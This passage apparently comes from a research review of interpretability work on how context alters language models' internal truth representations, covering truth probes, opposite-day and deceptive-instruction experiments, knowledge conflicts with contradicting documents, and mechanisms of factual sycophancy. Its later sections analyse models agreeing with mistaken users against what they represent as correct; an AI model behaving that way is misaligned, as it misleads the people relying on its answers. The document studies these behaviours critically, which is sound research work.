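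In all four models, the angle was close to 90° in the early layers, fell sharply, and then either levelled off or rose again. The fall began around layer 9 and ended near layer 15 in Llama and Mistral, and came later in the two smaller models. The angle never reached zero, so the document always changed the direction somewhat.

The study also compared documents that contradict what a model is expected to know with documents that agree with it. Contradicting documents produced larger angles, which grew again in the late layers of every model except SmolLM. To check that this wasn't just because the prompt was longer, the study replaced the documents with several kinds of random text. In Llama's last layer, contradicting documents turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees more than random text did, while agreeing documents turned it anywhere from 10 degrees less to 2 degrees more. The vector's squared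 length grew by 20% with contradicting documents and 34% with agreeing ones, but in Mistral it hardly changed.

These results are weaker evidence about truth than the name "truth vector" suggests. If a researcher mislabels a true statement as false, the refutation counts as the true completion, so $v_c$ and $v_{nc}$ both change sign, and neither the angle nor the ratio changes. The results would therefore be the same if every label were wrong. The study measured how a document changes the difference between a model told to support a statement and a model told to refute it. A separate steering experiment did use the labels, and its directions switched the answers in nearly all cases except in Qwen. It is also somewhat uncertain which documents contradicted the models' knowledge, because the dataset was designed for larger models, and these smaller ones may never have learned the facts.

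### Told to answer falsely

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a probe's readings over several turns of conversation. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, added "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and read the hidden state over that word. A logistic probe learned to separate correct from incorrect answers. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score before the logistic function turns it into a probability, the margin is

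$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $a_i^+$ is the correct answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the incorrect one. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If a later point in the conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, it contributes −3. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, so a negative margin means that the probe ranks the wrong answers above the right ones.

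The first test was a short game in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model then gives two absurd answers, one of which places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. With no conversation before the questions, the probe had separated right from wrong answers cleanly. The announcement greatly reduced the margin between them, and the two examples made it negative, so wrong answers scored higher than right ones. A similar probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed, as did both kinds of probe on Qwen3 14B.

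Gemma still had the information about physics that it needed to give the opposite answers, so the probe had probably learned to detect the answer the conversation called for, which in its training data was always the true one. Jayabahu produced the same confusion with allies and rivals, and Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy. They added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, labelled with the real answers, so that the new probe had to find something that stays the same when the required answer is reversed. They used this probe for the rest of their experiments.

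Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, tested a more direct instruction by telling models to be truthful, telling them to be deceptive and assess each statement incorrectly, or giving neither instruction. On simple affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 97% with the truthful prompt to 10% with the deceptive one. Other models complied less, and Mistral-7B still answered 92% of these statements correctly. Long and colleagues also trained probes on Llama and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict the answer the model had been told to give. The probes worked about as well in all three conditions. At layer 16 of Llama, one kind of probe was 83% accurate with the truthful prompt and 79% accurate with the deceptive one.

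Long and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the factual information when instructed to deceive, and that later layers switch the answer. But they trained a separate probe for each condition, and under the deceptive instruction the required answer is always the opposite of the truth. Reversing the sign of a probe for the truth turns it into a probe for the required answer, so the probe's accuracy can't show which of the two a layer represents. Applying the probe from the truthful condition to the deceptive one would have been more informative, because a reversal would have been visible, as it was on opposite day.

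They also used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that express each hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. In Llama, the average features under the deceptive instruction diverged from those under the truthful one mostly between layers 10 and 16. The truthful and neutral prompts stayed close together, so not every added instruction has a large effect. However, these averages combine true and false statements, and a shift common to both may mean only that the model represents being told to deceive, not that it represents the truth of the statements differently.

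### Conversations that reverse the probe

Lampinen and colleagues next gave Gemma two longer conversations that it had not written, as if it had taken part in them. One is part of a published exchange in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. For each conversation, they tested both general questions and questions about its subject, such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

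The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation, even with the retrained probe. Gemma's own answers changed similarly. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the researchers' labels.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
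| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Opposite day affected questions on every subject, while the conversations mainly affected questions on the subject discussed. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as a probe could read factuality, and persisted through the later layers. Probes trained with CCS did worse still, often performing below chance after a conversation even on general questions.

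Lampinen and colleagues also held the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself instead of replaying someone else's, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies made this necessary. The margin reversed again, so the effect doesn't depend on text Gemma would never have written. Hidden states depend only on the text and the weights, so they would have been identical to those in the replay if Gemma had produced the published conversation word for word. The experiment therefore can't show whether taking part in a conversation differs from reading one.

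The reversal seemed to depend on model size. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version changed little. The smallest model may be worse at following a long conversation, so this result doesn't show that its representations of facts are more stable.

The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states just before the answer. Steering along it made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" when no conversation came first, but more likely to answer "No" after the conversation about chakras. After the conversation about consciousness, it still made "Yes" more likely, so testing on that conversation alone would not have revealed the reversal. This experiment doesn't establish what causes the reversed readings, because the direction comes from a different token and predicts something different,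 namely whether the answer will be "Yes".

### Longer contexts and larger models

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, looked for similar changes in the answers of larger models. They asked a model for its position, then asked again after it had debated another model, faced attempts to persuade it, read long texts or done its own research. The debates and persuasion concerned moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer. The texts and research concerned political questions such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed. Its persuasion figures cover only attempts based on information, one of the five persuasion techniques in the study.

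| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |

Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position. These choices changed too. After debates, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its choices, while Claude changed 24.9% of its stated positions and 40.0% of its choices. During a longer attempt at persuasion, most of the change in stated positions came early, but the choices kept changing.

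They then tested whether particular sentences were responsible for the effect of reading. For a few texts and topics, they masked the sentences most closely related to the topic, or gave the model only those sentences. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading the full text, and still in 90% when the 200 most relevant sentences were masked. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information. However, the figure was also 90% when Grok 4 was given only the 50 most relevant sentences. Either part of these texts was enough on its own, so removing one could not show how much it contributed.

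This study shows that context affects the answers of larger models too. Geng and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so we can't tell whether the internal representation of truth changed. Moral and political questions also have no agreed answers, so we can't tell whether a model moved away from a correct one. A change of position might even be reasonable if the arguments were good.

### A new belief or a new role?

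Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that the probe's readings reflect the role Gemma is playing at that point than that the conversation about consciousness convinced Gemma it is conscious. Their best evidence is a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. If the arguments had changed a settled belief, there would be no reason for it to change back whenever the other character spoke.

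Stories had much less effect than conversations. When the model's previous reply was a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, the probe's readings on related questions hardly moved. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. Both stories were in the model's own turn, so attributing a claim to the model isn't enough to produce the larger effect. The probe also can't simply be tracking what is true in the described situation, because the first story does have a civilization inside the sun. It behaves more like a probe for what the current speaker would sincerely answer. An assistant that has just written a story would still say that nobody lives in the sun, but one that has spent several turns claiming to be conscious would probably repeat the claim.

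Sincerity may also explain why training on opposite day didn't protect the probe. Someone playing opposite day gives answers they don't believe, so the game separates what a speaker says from what they believe. The character in the conversation about chakras seems to mean what it says. Nothing in the probe's training separated a sincere speaker's beliefs from the facts, so the retrained probe could be tracking either.

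Some evidence is harder to explain as role-play. Lampinen and colleagues added one more exchange to the conversation about chakras, in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier replies. The margin for questions about chakras rose substantially but remained negative, although the model was now playing a critic. One exchange may not have fully established the new role, or the earlier claims may still have had some influence of their own. The margin for general questions fell, but Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so the probe's readings do not always change with the model's answers.

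The results of Sturgeon and colleagues also count against the idea that playing a role is enough to reverse a truth probe. They used the same probe before and after prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters, and its scores for the characters' false beliefs moved only slightly towards "true". The studies differ in their models, probes and questions, and any of these could explain the disagreement. The subject of the questions may matter especially. A model's statements about its own consciousness depend partly on which character it is, and a conversation can change the character more easily than it can change what the model has learned about chemistry.

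The conversation didn't change Gemma's weights in either case, so a new conversation would start from the original answers. It is unclear whether the hidden states still contained the learned answer while the probe's readings were reversed. The reversal shows only that the answer was no longer readable along one direction. In Jayabahu's game, one probe ranked the facts almost perfectly backwards while another read them perfectly from the same hidden states. A similar test on Gemma would train a new probe on many conversations in which the model sincerely defends something false, then apply it to a conversation on a subject not included in that training. If the new probe ranked the real answers higher, the conversation would have changed what the first probe was reading without removing what the model had learned. A failure would be less conclusive, because the information might still be there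 in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

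## What happens inside a model when a document contradicts what it learned?

A long conversation can change a probe's readings for several reasons at once. A short document that contradicts one fact is a simpler case, because a researcher can first check how the model answers without it. Suppose a model answers that the capital of France is Paris. If a researcher then puts the article about Lyon before the same question, the model has two possible answers, one from its weights and one from the article.

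Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) write $M(q)$ for the model's answer to a question $q$ when no other text comes before it. A conflict arises when the text before the question is incompatible with $M(q)$. Since $M(q)$ can be false, this includes cases where the document is correct and the model's answer is outdated, such as an article about a country's new capital, as well as cases where a false document contradicts a correct answer.

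In the standard test, researchers ask a model questions without a document and keep the ones it answers correctly. They then ask these again after a document that gives a different answer. The first step removes facts the model never learned, because a document can't contradict what the model learned if it learned nothing on the subject. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models text that credited books to the wrong authors, and the smaller Pythia and GPT-2 models almost never named the right ones. These models could not name the right authors without the false claim either, so their answers don't show that they followed the text over something they had learned.

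### Copying an answer or recalling it

An early account of the mechanism comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. Their prompts made a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for that country's capital. They looked for attention heads that favour either London or the learned answer, Warsaw. Each head adds a vector $r$ to the residual stream. The model's unembedding matrix holds a vector $u$ for each token, and the dot product of $u$ with the final hidden state gives the token's score, or logit. A head's preference for the learned answer is therefore

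$$(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}}) \cdot r$$

If this is consistently positive, the head is a memory head. If it is consistently negative, the head is a context head.

When the prompt contradicted the capital that Pythia-1.4b had learned, the model gave the learned capital 43% of the time and the prompt's capital 26% of the time. Yu and colleagues multiplied the values in one memory head by −0.7, which reduced the learned answers to 4% and raised the prompt's answers to 86%. Amplifying the same head raised the learned answers only to 50%. Multiplying by zero would have switched the head off, but multiplying by −0.7 makes it suppress the learned answer, so the large effect overstates how much the model normally depends on this head. The head also promoted geographical words in general, and on a dataset that covered other subjects, the same change made both the learned answer and the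 prompt's answer less common, so the head seems to be specialized for geography more than for memory.

### One prompt, layer by layer

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced both answers through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. One of their prompts was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer as if it were the last:

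$$\tilde{x}^{\ell} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x^{\ell})$$

This gives a score for "Apple" and one for "Google" at every layer and position, although the scores can be misleading in early layers. The numbers below are averages over 10,000 prompts of this form.

In the early layers, the score for "Apple" is highest over the word "iPhone". The first perceptron layer roughly doubles it, from 0.9 to 1.93 in the second sentence. The score for "Google" is highest over the word "Google". Attention then carries information about both to the last word, "by", where the model predicts the next word. From about the fifth layer, "Google" scores higher than "Apple" there. Several heads in the later layers copy "Google" from the first sentence, while two heads in the last two layers favour "Apple". Both scores keep rising to around 15, and "Google" ends higher in 96% of cases.

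The two heads that favour "Apple" also attend to the word "Google". They help the learned answer mainly by lowering the score of "Google", so they carry information about the claim in the prompt rather than about who developed the iPhone. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the answer given in the prompt by 5, GPT-2 small gave the learned answer in 50% of cases, up from 4%.

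*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* also traces the order in which a model processes such a conflict, mainly in GPT-2 XL. Early perceptron layers add information to the hidden states at the country and city tokens. The last token then collects information about the question, and late attention heads bring in the competing answers. When the prompt stated "The capital of France is Rome", blocking the last token's attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, while blocking its attention to "France" made "Paris" less probable. A document that contradicts the learned answer can therefore also help the model recall it.

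Another experiment put a true statement and a false one before the question. GPT-2 XL then chose the learned answer 97.6% of the time, but it apparently copied "Paris" from the true statement instead of retrieving it from its weights. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model used what it learned in training.

Across eight models, pruning attention heads raised the share of learned answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning heads chosen on capitals helped less with other topics. In GPT-2 XL, it raised the share of learned answers about continents only from 41.5% to 53.1%.

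Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, tested how widely Ortu and colleagues' account applies. Only 5,179 of the original 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 passed the first step of the standard test. Using a properly filtered set of prompts, they reproduced most of the findings on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. But attention heads were much less specialized in Llama 3.1 8B. One head strongly promoted the answer in the prompt, and several contributed a little to the learned answer.

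They also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", and the score of the answer given in the prompt fell markedly. Part of the apparent conflict had therefore come from the model's tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way. Some prompts had the opposite fault because the subject already contained the learned answer, as "Apple A5" does, so a model can copy "Apple" without recalling anything.

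### The same head can help either answer

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether each head in Gemma-2b has a fixed job, as the terms "memory head" and "context head" suggest. They varied how the document presented its claim. One version was a single false sentence about a capital, and another was a coherent paragraph of persuasive evidence for the same falsehood. They removed heads one at a time and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

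| Head removed (layer, head) | Document's answer: false sentence / persuasive paragraph | Learned answer: false sentence / persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 / +0.04 | −0.03 / −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 / +0.08 | −0.04 / −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 / −0.17 | −0.08 / +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 / −0.13 | −0.03 / +0.07 |

After the false sentence, all four heads behaved like memory heads, since removing them helped the document's answer. After the paragraph, removing two of the four hurt that answer instead. A head's contribution depends on what earlier layers have put into the residual stream, so a researcher can't label it once and rely on the label for every document.

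Helpful interventions also interfered with each other. After persuasive paragraphs, the learned answer had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most useful component raised this to 0.12, and on the top three to 0.24, but on the top ten to only 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong's method therefore selects heads that have the same effect in every type of conflict. It runs the model once to record these heads' outputs, then again with scaled copies of those outputs added. This restored the learned answer in most cases, even after a persuasive paragraph.

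### What decides which answer the model gives

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiments on capitals with 31 models and added five other kinds of fact, such as the sports that athletes play. Larger models gave the learned answer more often (rank correlation 0.53). Yu and colleagues had found that models give the learned answer more often for countries that are mentioned frequently. This effect appeared in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, perhaps because those two models trained on enough text to learn even the rare facts well.

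Training after the initial stage had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate of learned answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models. Phrasing had a larger effect. Replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed Qwen3-14B's rate of learned answers by 95 points.

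A coherent passage supporting the false claim made the document's answer more probable in every model. But irrelevant text could also have a large effect. When 128 tokens about plant cells separated the false statement from the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the document's answer 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same filler often made Qwen3 and Ministral-3 less likely to give the document's answer. Whether a model follows a document in one such test is therefore weak evidence of how firmly it has learned the fact.

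The logit lens gave more uniform results, with a clear gap between the two answers opening only in the second half of the layers in all the model families. Conflicts between two facts in the weights can appear even later. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained one copy of GPT-2 XL on contradictory biographies of invented people and another on consistent ones. The two copies' predictions were about equally certain until layer 40 of 48, after which predictions from the copy trained on contradictory biographies became less certain.

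### Probes that detect a conflict

If a model internally represents the conflict between a document and what it learned, a probe might detect that conflict before the model answers. Bae and colleagues looked for such a signal in Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used false statements about capitals and Olympic champions, and programming tasks in which they told the model in a notice that a function from its earlier solution no longer existed.

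The 8-billion-parameter model almost never accepted a false capital (0.5% of cases) but usually accepted a false Olympic champion (77%). When given a notice that a function had been removed, it still used the function in 83% of cases. The notices were invented, so ignoring them was not necessarily a mistake, and the test doesn't show how models treat real changes to a library.

Linear probes on the last layers separated conflicting statements from true ones with over 97% accuracy on questions and over 99% on code. The result on questions may be less impressive than it looks, because the false statements about capitals in the behavioural test covered only 30 countries, with 29 wrong cities each. If the 871 false statements in the probing data came from the same countries, a probe that only recognized those countries could classify about 97% of the statements about capitals correctly.

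In a harder test, probes trained on the questions were applied to the programming tasks. Their accuracy was mostly close to chance (50%), but in the largest model it rose over layers 18 to 21, peaking at 80.65%. A rise across four neighbouring layers is unlikely to be an accident, although choosing the best of 32 layers makes the result look better than it is. In some layers of the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was well below chance, as low as 28%, so a direction learned on one kind of conflict can point the wrong way on another.

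Predicting which answer the model will choose is a different task. Bae and colleagues cite work by Tighidet and colleagues in which linear probes predicted whether a model would rely on its learned knowledge or on the prompt. The most informative hidden states were in the middle layers, particularly at the words that express the relation, such as "capital of". This is more interesting than success in the final layers, where a probe may only be reading the answer the model is about to give.

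Neither kind of probe returns the answer the model learned. Still, a probe that really detected contradiction would be evidence that the model's computation had drawn on learned knowledge, because nothing in the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" marks it as false.

### Does it matter who made the claim?

Bae and colleagues also attributed some of the false statements to an authority. The smallest Llama model accepted the new capital in 48% of cases when it was stated plainly, but in 17% when the country's president announced it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the rates were 8% and 2%. The drop may have nothing to do with the source, because the plain statement is closer in form to the question, which makes its answer easier to copy.

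Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, kept each claim the same and changed only the words that introduced it. Each item began with an everyday scene, such as wet ground, and a statement about it, such as that it has rained. The model gave a probability for the statement and then, in separate runs, gave it again after a new claim that supported or counted against the statement. The claim followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

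Let $p_0$ be the original probability, $p_S$ the probability after supporting information and $p_W$ the probability after opposing information. The average movement in the expected direction is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_S - p_0) - (p_W - p_0)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_S - p_W)$$

With "you learned", $s$ ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points across 15 combinations of model and settings. With "someone said", $s$ was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of the 15. Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-120b showed no clear reduction. The table shows the average change in probability for five models.

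| Model | Opposing, "you learned" | Opposing, "someone said" | Supporting, "you learned" | Supporting, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −21.3 | −18.3 | +15.9 | +15.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −25.6 | −25.7 | +14.4 | +4.7 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −24.7 | −16.5 | +25.9 | +23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −18.6 | −13.9 | +25.4 | +24.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | −28.7 | −23.5 | +27.9 | +24.9 |

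The models discounted hearsay only slightly. gpt-6.1-sol's probability still moved about four fifths as far. In the first three models, as well as reducing the shift, hearsay made the probability move the wrong way more often, from 9% to 12% of cases in gpt-6.1-sol and from 16% to 22% in OLMo-2-7B.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the source. Saying that somebody "learned" something implies that it is true, so the change to "someone said" removes an endorsement as well as adding an anonymous speaker. The scenes also involve no facts the model had already learned, so Jhang's results concern how models weigh new information, not how they resolve a conflict with what they already know. Named sources and users, whose claims are the subject of the next section, may have different effects.

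### The same answer on different amounts of evidence

Two models can give the same answer and still respond differently to a document that contradicts it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, separate the content of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the prediction is worth. They used coin tosses because the right calculation is known. An ideal observer who starts with no preference among possible biases and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should predict heads with probability

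$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a predicted probability of 0.5 that the next toss is heads. After one more head, the first prediction rises to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

To measure weight, Li, Wu and colleagues varied the share of heads in the old evidence, $\pi$, and the share in $m$ new tosses, $\kappa$. They then fitted

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

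For the ideal observer, $a = n/(n+m+2)$ and $S = m/(n+m+2)$, so the weight $w$ equals $n$, the number of old tosses. The weight should be the same whether the prompt lists the tosses one by one or gives only the totals, and whether the question is about the probability of heads on the next toss or the expected number of heads in the next hundred.

It made a large difference in the nine open-weight models, which had 8 to 397 billion parameters. The old evidence was always 64 tosses, so every entry below should be 64.

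| Model | Next toss: list / totals | Next hundred: list / totals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32 / 13 | 40 / 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 / 42 | 24 / 128 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 / 107 | 38 / 151 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 / 25 | 20 / 9 |

Li, Wu and colleagues propose that these models estimate the amount of evidence behind an answer from the text each time they respond, rather than keeping a count. Two further results fit this account. When three of the models reasoned in writing and wrote down the totals first, they gave both forms of evidence a weight of 58 to 67, and their answers followed the written totals even when they had miscounted. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, steering could produce the same prediction as a real list of tosses, but sixteen new tosses removed most of the effect, while an unrelated passage of the same length did not. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered prediction lasted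 about as well as one from a real list, so the account may not apply to every model design. Not every commercial model showed the problem either. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64.

The source's reliability mattered here too, though few models accounted for it well. Some prompts included a probability reported by a source that had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. A careful reader would discount the less reliable source from the start and abandon its report once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models the researchers ran on their own machines, only Qwen3-32B did both.

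All of these beliefs came from the prompt. A model can't reread the text that taught it a fact in training, and Li, Wu and colleagues leave open how much contradicting evidence would outweigh such a fact. Their method could measure this by adding contradicting documents one at a time and recording how many it takes to change the model's answer. A truth probe's score for "Paris is the capital of France" would not give that number.

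### Can the learned answer still be read?

A probe can recover the learned answer only if the hidden states still contain it while the model is giving the document's answer. The iPhone experiment suggests that they do in GPT-2 small, since the score for "Apple" kept rising even in the many cases where "Google" scored higher. But Ortu and colleagues traced only these two names. A sentence about a phone may raise the score of every technology company, so a further test should check whether "Apple" scores higher than a company that is neither the right answer nor the one in the prompt.

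The interventions supply some of this missing evidence. Strengthening two heads that mostly suppress "Google" was enough to make the model answer "Apple" in half the cases. Those heads do little to promote "Apple", so "Apple" must already have been a strong second choice. This argument is weaker for persuasive paragraphs, where Li, Chen and Tong had to change the output of several heads to restore the learned answer. Such a change affects every later layer and may cause the model to retrieve a fact from its weights that it would not otherwise have retrieved.

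A direct test would train a probe to identify a country's capital from hidden states, using prompts with and without false documents, and then apply it to new countries where the model repeats the document's error. The probe should score the learned capital above other cities that the document doesn't mention. Mallen and colleagues came close to this when their probes recovered the truth from prompts containing the name Bob, but the model's errors on those prompts came from fine-tuning, not from a document it had read. With small models and one-sentence contradictions, a probe can probably still recover the learned answer, ranked second to the document's. Experiments haven't yet settled whether this holds for long, persuasive documents or for the leading models.

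## When a model agrees with a mistaken user, has its internal answer changed?

A user who believes that Lyon is the capital of France can mislead a model much as a false article can. Researchers use the term "factual sycophancy" for cases where a model endorses a false claim because the user appears to believe it, and would otherwise reject the claim. The model may still represent the correct answer internally and agree with the user anyway, as the word "sycophancy" suggests, or the user's claim may have changed its internal answer. The reply would look the same in both cases, so it can't show which one occurred.

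### Three explanations

When a model agrees with a mistaken user, it may have worked out the right answer before later layers replaced it with the user's. This explanation, *override*, is the closest to the everyday meaning of sycophancy. In *blocking*, the user's claim keeps the right answer from forming at all. Or the model may treat the claim as evidence and revise its answer, as it would for a claim from anyone else. This is *in-context updating*, which includes sensible revisions as well as mistaken ones.

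| Explanation | Middle layers | Late layers | Same claim from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The right answer takes the lead | The user's answer overtakes it | Less effect, if the override serves to please the user |
| Blocking | The right answer never takes the lead | The user's answer leads | No prediction |
| Updating | No prediction | The user's answer leads | Same effect, if the source is equally credible |

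Override and blocking concern when the answer changes, while updating concerns why. Updating could therefore be true together with either of the others.

### Following both answers through the layers

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Before each question, a user said he believed a particular wrong option was right. The models agreed with him 63.7% of the time on average. Only part of that agreement is sycophancy, because the figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, and a model that guessed at random among the four options would agree 25% of the time.

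To find out when the user's answer gains the upper hand, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This gives a logit $l_x$ for each option $x$ at every layer. They rescaled it to a "decision score",

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

where $l_{\max}$ and $l_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest of the four logits. The leading option scores 1 and the last scores 0. Logits of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give scores of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, but so do logits of 4.3, 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0. The score therefore shows which option is ahead but not how far ahead it is.

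In the first ten layers of Llama, the average scores favoured neither the right answer nor the user's. The scores separated at around layers 16 to 19, where the right answer pulled ahead unless the prompt included the user's opinion. In that case, the user's answer pulled ahead, and the right answer never gained a strong lead at any layer. Override would require the right answer to lead before the late layers overturned it, so this result counts against override. The result isn't conclusive, because an average can hide questions on which the right answer did lead for a while, and because the logit lens detects only information already in the form the model uses for output.

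Wang and colleagues also patched hidden states between runs with and without the opinion. In Llama, copying a state from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction produced sycophantic answers in runs without the opinion. But they patched the layer where the two runs differed most, which was the last of Llama's 32. Almost no computation remains after that layer, so the experiment confirms that the final state determines the answer but doesn't show how that state came about.

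### Has the right answer gone?

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, argue that the right answer is erased rather than just blocked. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions from medical licensing exams, each followed by a hint that someone with a certain level of training favors a particular wrong answer. They trained probes to read the correct letter from hidden states in runs without a hint, then applied these probes to runs with one. On questions where a physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%.

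An accuracy of 5% is far below the roughly 25% that a probe would get by guessing, so these probes must have been detecting the hinted letter. When there was no hint, the correct letter on these questions was also the letter the model was about to give, so the probes could have learned to detect either. Jayabahu produced the same confusion with allies and rivals. A probe trained on runs both with and without hints might have found the right answer in the same hidden states.

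The order of the prompt gives another reason to doubt erasure. Information only moves forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones, so a hint that follows the question can't alter the hidden states over the question and its options. Anything the model had computed there about the right answer was still available to later tokens. One of Joswin and colleagues' examples also fits badly with their conclusion, because the hint changed the model's choice of letter but not its medical reasoning. Asked to reason in writing about a diabetic patient, Gemma worked out the same urine values with and without the hint, including low bicarbonate, but with the hint it chose the option that listed bicarbonate as raised.

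*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested truth probes on answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had changed to match a user who claimed expertise. If the model still represented these answers as false in the way it represents ordinary false statements, a standard truth probe should detect them, but the AUROC was only about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on every kind of example, including sycophantic answers, separated them from honest ones well, so the hidden states do distinguish the two, but mostly not along the usual truth direction. Probes for other kinds of truth transferred better to sycophantic answers in the version of the model without assistant training (0.74, compared with 0.62 after that training). Assistant training thus seems to move the representation of sycophantic answers away from that of ordinary falsehoods.

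### Does the model register the mistake?

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides the best evidence for override. Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their writes to the residual stream differed between prompts where the user stated a wrong opinion and prompts where the user stated a right one. A second ranking compared false statements with true ones in the same way. In twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. The overlap seems to depend on judging correctness. When Pandey replaced the true and false statements with a task that required no such judgement, the number of shared heads in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 out of 15 to 5.

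Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (69% to 70%). Training that makes a model less sycophantic seems to leave these heads in place. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with 39% of wrong opinions, while Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer assistant training, agreed with 3.5%. The number of shared heads was similar, at 57 and 51 out of 72.

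Pandey concludes that models register the error and agree anyway. The silencing experiment shows that these heads help Gemma resist a mistaken user. But Pandey found the heads by averaging over all the prompts with wrong opinions, and Gemma resisted most of those. The averages could look much the same even if the "this is wrong" signal were present whenever Gemma resisted and absent whenever it gave in. The problem is worse in Llama-3.3-70B, which almost always resisted. To show that a model registers the error and agrees anyway, one would have to find the signal in the cases where it agreed.

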